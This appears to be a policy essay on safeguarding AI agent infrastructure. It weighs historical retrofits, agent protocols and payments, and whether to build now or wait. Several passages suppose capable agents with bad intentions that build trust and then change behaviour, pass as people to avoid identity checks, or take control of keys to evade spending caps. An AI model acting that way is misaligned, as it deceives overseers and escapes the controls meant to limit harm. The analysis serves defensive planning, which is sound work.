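| Safeguard | Who could press others to adopt it | Who paid | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route records | Nobody across the whole internet | Each network | 16 years from the YouTube hijack to half of IPv4 routes |
| HTTPS | A few browser makers | Sponsors paid for free certificates, and site owners for other changes | About 5 years from 30–45% to 95–99% of visits in Chrome |
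| Chip cards | Four card networks | Mainly merchants | 11 years from the first announcement to nearly 90% of in-person payments |
| Signed calls | Congress and the FCC, within the United States | Phone companies | More than 6 years from the law to 55% of calls |

The two most complete retrofits, HTTPS and chip cards, had gatekeepers that almost everyone else needed. Websites can't risk alarming Chrome's users, and few shops can refuse Visa. BGP has no such gatekeeper. A gatekeeper doesn't guarantee a complete retrofit, though. The FCC has legal power over American phone companies and still allowed many exceptions.

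Those who can add a safeguard also have to lose something if they delay. The 2015 rule made shops without chip terminals pay for counterfeit fraud, and the "Not Secure" label could drive visitors away from a website. By contrast, a phone company that signs a scammer's calls earns money from them, while the victims bear the losses.

An upgrade is easier to adopt if it is cheap and works alongside the old system. The chip-card case suggests that a strong enough liability rule can get even an expensive upgrade adopted. But criminals can use the old system for as long as it remains available, so a retrofit isn't complete until someone switches the old system off.

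Four well-known cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, but they give a rough way to judge the standards that agents use.

| Agent standard | Who maintains it | Who could enforce a new safeguard | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | Agentic AI Foundation | AI companies with widely used products | Use other software, or call a service's API directly |
| Web Bot Auth | A working group of the IETF | Websites, and companies such as Cloudflare that filter their traffic | Leave requests unsigned and pass as a person |
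| AP2 and Verifiable Intent, used with cards | FIDO Alliance | Card networks and banks | Pay by another method |
| x402 | x402 Foundation | Circle, which issues USDC, and the largest facilitators | Use another token or facilitator |

Card payments meet the conditions best. The networks could repeat the 2015 approach by placing liability for fraud on whoever accepts an agent's order without a valid mandate. This could be quicker than the 2015 change because it would mostly require new software instead of new terminals. A shop can't inspect the model behind an order, though, so some of the liability would have to fall on AI companies. The rules are still at an early stage. EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card standard, says in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that one of its task forces will explore payments by agents.

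Tool protocols resemble HTTPS in that the most popular clients can push servers to adopt a safeguard. If ChatGPT and its main rivals stopped connecting to servers that lacked one, most developers would add it. Many servers would be easy to change because they are thin layers over existing APIs. MCP's maintainers added an authorisation standard within four months of the protocol's launch, but publishing a standard doesn't update the servers already online.

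Agent identity looks more like caller ID, because a signature doesn't show that an agent has good intentions, and websites can't simply reject every visitor without a signature. Circle, which issues USDC, can act as a gatekeeper for the x402 payment protocol only as long as sellers keep using USDC.

### Years to retrofit, months between models

If a new generation of models arrives every six months, the rapid spread of HTTPS took ten generations, chip cards took 22, and route records took 32 to cover half of IPv4 routes. On OSWorld, computer-use agents went from far below students' level to slightly above it in about two years. If people began a retrofit only when a dangerous model appeared, that model and several successors would probably be in use before the retrofit was finished.

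AI could speed up the work by rewriting old software, much as automation made certificates easy to obtain. But programming caused only part of the delay in these cases. Shops waited for approval of their checkout systems, phone companies kept old equipment, and many network operators had little reason to act.

Partial adoption also helps less against a capable agent that looks for gaps than it does against accidents. If 90% of 10,000 services add a safeguard, they might prevent about 90% of accidents, but an agent planning a theft can still choose from 1,000 unprotected services. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about the web, where an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit.

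Controls work much faster when somebody already has the power to use them. PCCW Global ended the YouTube hijack with a single decision, though it also cut off Pakistan Telecom's legitimate routes. STI-GA reports that many phone companies lost or gained authorisation to sign calls in 2025 after orders from the FCC. Certificates for signing calls also expire, so companies have to prove regularly that they are still entitled to them. A card network can suspend agents' credentials, and an AI company can disconnect a tool from its own products.

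The owner of a system can take a step like suspending every agent's card only if it will accept the disruption, which grows as more businesses depend on agents. Suspension might be tolerable while agents make few purchases, but much less so once they order medicine and pay wages.

Premise 5 is therefore too broad. It is weak for card payments and for tools reached through the main AI products, because a few companies can withdraw access within hours or days. It is much stronger for safeguards that many independent parties would have to adopt, such as credentials tied to a model version, and for agents that pass as people or pay in tokens nobody can freeze.

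## Building early or waiting for safeguards

Some safeguards take a decade to spread, while new models arrive every few months. One response is to build agent infrastructure now, so that people have learned to supervise it by the time a dangerous model appears. Another is to hold back wallets, credentials and connections, which a dangerous model would inherit, until the safeguards work.

### Learning from weaker agents

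Chan and colleagues favour starting early, arguing that progress on agent infrastructure can prepare society for more advanced agents. Their argument draws on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the falling cost of training. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given model, controls on developers cover less of the risk. Society then also needs to adapt by reducing the harm an ability does once it is widely available.

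Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a shop can avoid fraud by turning away agents without a credential, a bank can defend against it by declining a fraudulent agent's payment, and a refund can remedy it. People choose among such measures by assessing a risk, trying a response, and measuring whether it worked.

Weak agents let builders measure failures while the harm is tolerable. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. Finding that gap through a 30-hour outage at one startup did less harm than finding it through an attack on thousands of Railway's customers would have.

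The same framework supports waiting, because avoidance includes denying an AI system the resources it needs to do harm. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond. Society took decades to act on smoking, even after people widely understood the danger.

Standards are also easier to change while few people use them. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its old protocol in favour of TCP/IP. IPv6, a newer addressing system standardised in 1998, still reaches only about half of internet users. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) draws on this history to argue that agent protocols need security early. It may already be late for that, since the agent protocol MCP had more than 70,000 candidate servers within about 15 months of its launch, while the internet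 took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

Early use can improve a standard too. In the 1980s, governments and large computer companies backed OSI, a rival to TCP/IP that international committees specified in detail before anyone had working versions. OSI was so complex that companies struggled to make compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were doing their work by email over TCP/IP. A government that tried to finish the rules for agents before allowing anyone to use them could make the same mistake.

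Another reason to build early is that services can draw agents into supervised channels more easily now than after developers have built their products around imitating people.

### What arrives first, and what stays

One argument for waiting is that companies can sell access but earn little from protecting strangers. Chan and colleagues add that AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict profitable activities, such as making purchases or viewing adverts. They compare AI companies with social media companies, which have not offered settings to reduce sensational content.

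In 2026, protocols for tools, payments and communication between agents are spreading, and companies are converging on how to give agents credentials. Ways to detect and repair harm are less mature, and most exist only inside individual products. When MCP's maintainers opened an official registry of servers, they left code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions for later versions.

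Insecure designs can also outlast the reasons for them. MCP's first authorisation framework relied on a method that lets a client register itself with a server it has never dealt with. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested. The November 2025 specification switched to another method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

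A dispute in April 2026 shows how quickly such changes become hard to make. The company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software passes the command for starting a local server to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the client's settings can therefore run any program. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing local server from launching until its developer published a description in a new format. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy and that application developers should add the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP, but they don't claim to have measured one.

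Experience with weak agents can also mislead. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. A capable agent with bad intentions could build trust in the same way. Even without deception, a defence that suits one model may not suit the next. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's susceptibility to scams changes little, whereas the models behind agents change every few months. These changes sometimes help, because a new model may resist tricks that fooled the old one.

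Lessons from weak agents are therefore most useful when they don't depend on how the agent behaves. For example, Railway's deletion delay works the same way no matter who requests the deletion, while a filter that recognises the typical errors of last year's models may miss a stronger model's errors entirely.

### If infrastructure is delayed while models improve

People have had a similar argument about pauses in AI training. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman asks when a limit on training compute would cause unusually rapid progress later. This would happen only if AI companies could catch up with where they would have been without the limit, and if the limit ended suddenly or failed to hold. Stein-Perlman expects companies to catch up only partially, because they learn from each large training run how to do the next one.

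After a delay, some parts of the infrastructure would probably take much longer to put in place than others. AI systems can already turn existing APIs into tools for agents, so developers could probably build most of the missing tools within weeks. Banks would need much longer to agree on who pays for an agent's mistakes, and their staff would start with no experience of handling these disputes.

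Suppose the tools take one month to build, and the safeguards then take 18 months of real use to get right. Whenever building starts, agents have 18 months of access with immature safeguards. In the earlier fraud example, a weak agent with the new infrastructure succeeded in about 1% of attempts and a strong one in 58%. At 1,000 attempts a month, about 175 frauds succeed over those 18 months if the agents are weak, but about 10,500 succeed if building waits until the strong agent arrives.

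This calculation favours an early start only if safeguards developed on weak agents also work on strong ones. If people have to develop new safeguards for the strong agent, the early start has added 175 frauds and prevented almost none. The calculation also assumes that safeguards have to be developed through real use. If companies could perfect them in tests before giving any agent access, waiting would avoid both sets of frauds. Stein-Perlman thinks preparing society largely requires wide deployment, although alarming demonstrations could provide some of that preparation.

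The second question is whether the delay would end suddenly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways a limit on training could end, including an expiry date, a rival country's breakthrough and a court ruling, and all of these could also end a delay to infrastructure. Agents could also evade the delay, since they can already use ordinary websites and public blockchains. The delay would mostly bind companies that regulators can find, such as Visa and OpenAI, and those companies' safeguards would benefit most from practice.

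Defenders of pauses reply to the overhang argument that a rush at the end of a pause is a side effect, and would have to be very large to outweigh the direct benefit of the time gained. For infrastructure, the direct benefit is that a dangerous model that arrived during the delay would have less access. They also argue that a rush reduces preparation time only if it is faster than the gradual progress it replaces.

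They also reply that a pause reduces investment in everything a later rush would need, and that some steps can't begin until others are finished. The argument about steps applies well to banks, which can't safely approve agents' purchases until they have settled who is liable. The investment argument is weaker here. Its proponents accept that a sudden jump is more likely if a pause holds back one input while the rest keep improving. Delaying only wallets and credentials would do that, because models would keep improving.

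### Four policies in between

Governments and companies don't have to choose between building everything now and building nothing.

| Policy | Who could enforce it | Main cost | Premise it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the governing parts first | Card networks, regulators and AI companies with popular products | Useful services launch later | 1 and 5: money for access also pays for safeguards, which are in place from the start |
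| Cap value and speed, and raise the caps with evidence | Banks, payment companies and wallet providers | Large or urgent jobs need a person | 3: a skilled agent can do less with limited access |
| Grant access that lapses unless someone renews it | AI companies and services that issue credentials | Interrupted tasks and more requests for approval | 2: a new model doesn't automatically inherit everything |
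| Apply stricter rules to permissionless rails | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and companies that provide wallets | Some burden on people who use the same services | 4 and 5: money that is hard to recover is also harder to obtain |

Some safeguards are easier to require at launch than others. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks help even if few companies adopt them, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. A card network could therefore require a working cancellation system from the first company that lets agents shop unattended. Introducing IDs takes more coordination. *Towards an Agent-First Web* deliberately starts with proposals that companies can adopt without a standards body, but accepts that agents will be only partly identifiable if some developers don't take part.

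Merchants may resist rollbacks, but governments can overrule them, as the United States did when it gave cardholders a legal right to dispute fraudulent charges. Chan and colleagues also suggest that infrastructure for abilities agents don't yet have could wait.

AI Impacts recommends thinking in advance about what follows a limit on training, and suggests that a gradually rising ceiling may be better than one that just ends. Caps on agents' spending could also rise as evidence of safety accumulates. For example, agents could start with a cap of $100 a day that doubles after 300,000 payments without a theft. If the true rate were one theft in 100,000 payments, the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower.

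The count should restart when the model changes. This would hardly delay a product that handles millions of payments a month, but it could hold back a small company for years. The calculation also treats payments as independent, so a model would pass the test if it behaved well at first, as the Postmark server did, and changed only once its cap was high enough. The cap would still limit the loss from each agent on the day it changed its behaviour.

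Banks can enforce a dollar limit more easily than a limit on what the money is used for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Some companies are adopting caps voluntarily. Walmart announced in October that customers would be able to set spending limits for agents and require approval before a purchase (Cross, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, 2026). The payment processor FIS has called for virtual cards for agents, with spending limits and lists of permitted merchants.

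Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a powerful system available gradually so that society has time to adapt. A developer could offer a new model first as a chatbot, then in agents that ask before each purchase, and only after that let it use the standing permissions that people gave its predecessor. The developer can do this inside its own products without asking shops to check model versions. It would lose some sales to rivals that skipped the wait, so it might want a rule that applies to all developers, though such a rule would not bind a person who runs an open model at home.

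Governments could set stricter rules for agents that pay on public blockchains than for agents that pay by card. Banks can reverse many card payments, so learning from mistakes there costs less money. Governments can't postpone blockchains that already exist, but they can limit how much money companies put behind agents that use them. For example, a provider might let an agent spend $500 a month by card but hold only $20 in stablecoins. The $20 would still cover 200 purchases at ten cents each, and most x402 payments are smaller. An agent that controlled its own key could ignore the limit, so regulators would also need Denton's other financial controls on exchanges and sellers.

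### Which mistake would be worse

The choice is difficult because nobody knows yet whether the safeguards will work against much stronger agents.

| | Safeguards prove adequate | Safeguards prove inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | People get the benefits early, and stronger agents arrive in a system that people know how to supervise | Stronger agents inherit wide access, and businesses that depend on agents resist cutting them off |
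| **Wait** | People lose years of benefits and practice, and may have to build in a hurry later | Stronger agents find less access at first, but can still use websites, stolen accounts and existing blockchains |

Let q be the chance that the safeguards prove adequate, B the loss to society from waiting if they would have worked, and C the loss from building now if they fail. On average, building now is better when qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(B + C). If B and C are equal, building now is better when the safeguards are more likely than not to work. If C is nine times B, the safeguards must be more than 90% likely to work.

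The answer can differ for each piece of infrastructure. C is fairly small for a capped card that a bank can cancel, but much larger for an uncapped wallet with no issuer that can freeze the money, so someone could reasonably support the card today and oppose the wallet for years.

Several facts could change a reader's mind:

- **How well old safeguards hold up.** Researchers could test last year's spending controls and filters against this year's strongest models. If the safeguards kept working without changes, q would rise. Repeated failures would favour waiting.
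- **What a strong agent can do without help.** If it does nearly as much harm through ordinary websites as with special infrastructure, then C is small and waiting protects few people.
- **Whether operators will really cut agents off.** A card network could suspend agents' credentials for an hour as a drill. If shops and customers coped, building early would look safer. If the network refused to hold the drill because too many businesses would suffer, that would be evidence of lock-in.
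- **How much time is left.** Eighteen months of practice is little use if a dangerous model arrives in three. OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, so in hacking, the period for practising on weak agents may be nearly over.

### What governments and standards bodies chose in 2026

Governments have mostly let companies build while they work on guidance. In January, Singapore published what *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls the first national governance framework specifically for agents. It covers limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibilities. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the framework.

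The United States chose to encourage adoption and develop standards at the same time. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February, covers interoperability, security, and testing. According to Bucknall and colleagues, its aims include trusted adoption and American technological dominance. In August, Fisher argued on NIST's blog, in *Back to the Future* (2026), that agents need a strong identity foundation, but noted that businesses were already deploying them rapidly. In October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

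The government's own systems are no further ahead. An official admitted in August that federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In September, Congress was still discussing who should be responsible for agents that move money, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

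The most detailed American advice on stopping agents is for the companies that develop them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. They include shutting down unwanted activity, checking that containment works before an agent resumes, and notifying the government. The practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents, but they don't require a shop or bank to install anything.

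Private companies make many of the decisions about timing. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP and A2A, gives each of its top-tier members a seat on its governing board. Its charter caps that tier at eight members, and the current eight include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The next tier shares one seat, and the lower tiers have none. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the IETF, where a randomly selected committee of participants appoints the leaders. Companies also have a lot of influence at the IETF, because they can pay employees to take part full-time. But at the foundation, the companies that profit most from agents' access have most of the formal power to decide how long that access should wait for safeguards.

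Some large American banks have chosen to wait, at least with other companies' agents. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab block unauthorised third-party agents from moving customers' money. This protects customers but also shields the firms from competition.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has come closest to a middle course. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). It issued guidance in November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA sees benefits in agents and is talking to companies that want to offer them to consumers. Its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at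 speed and scale.

Some of these products may need the FCA's authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they evolve. A company could therefore face a new review when its agent starts to do more. But a change in what the product does is what prompts the review, so switching to a much stronger model for the same tasks might not lead to one.
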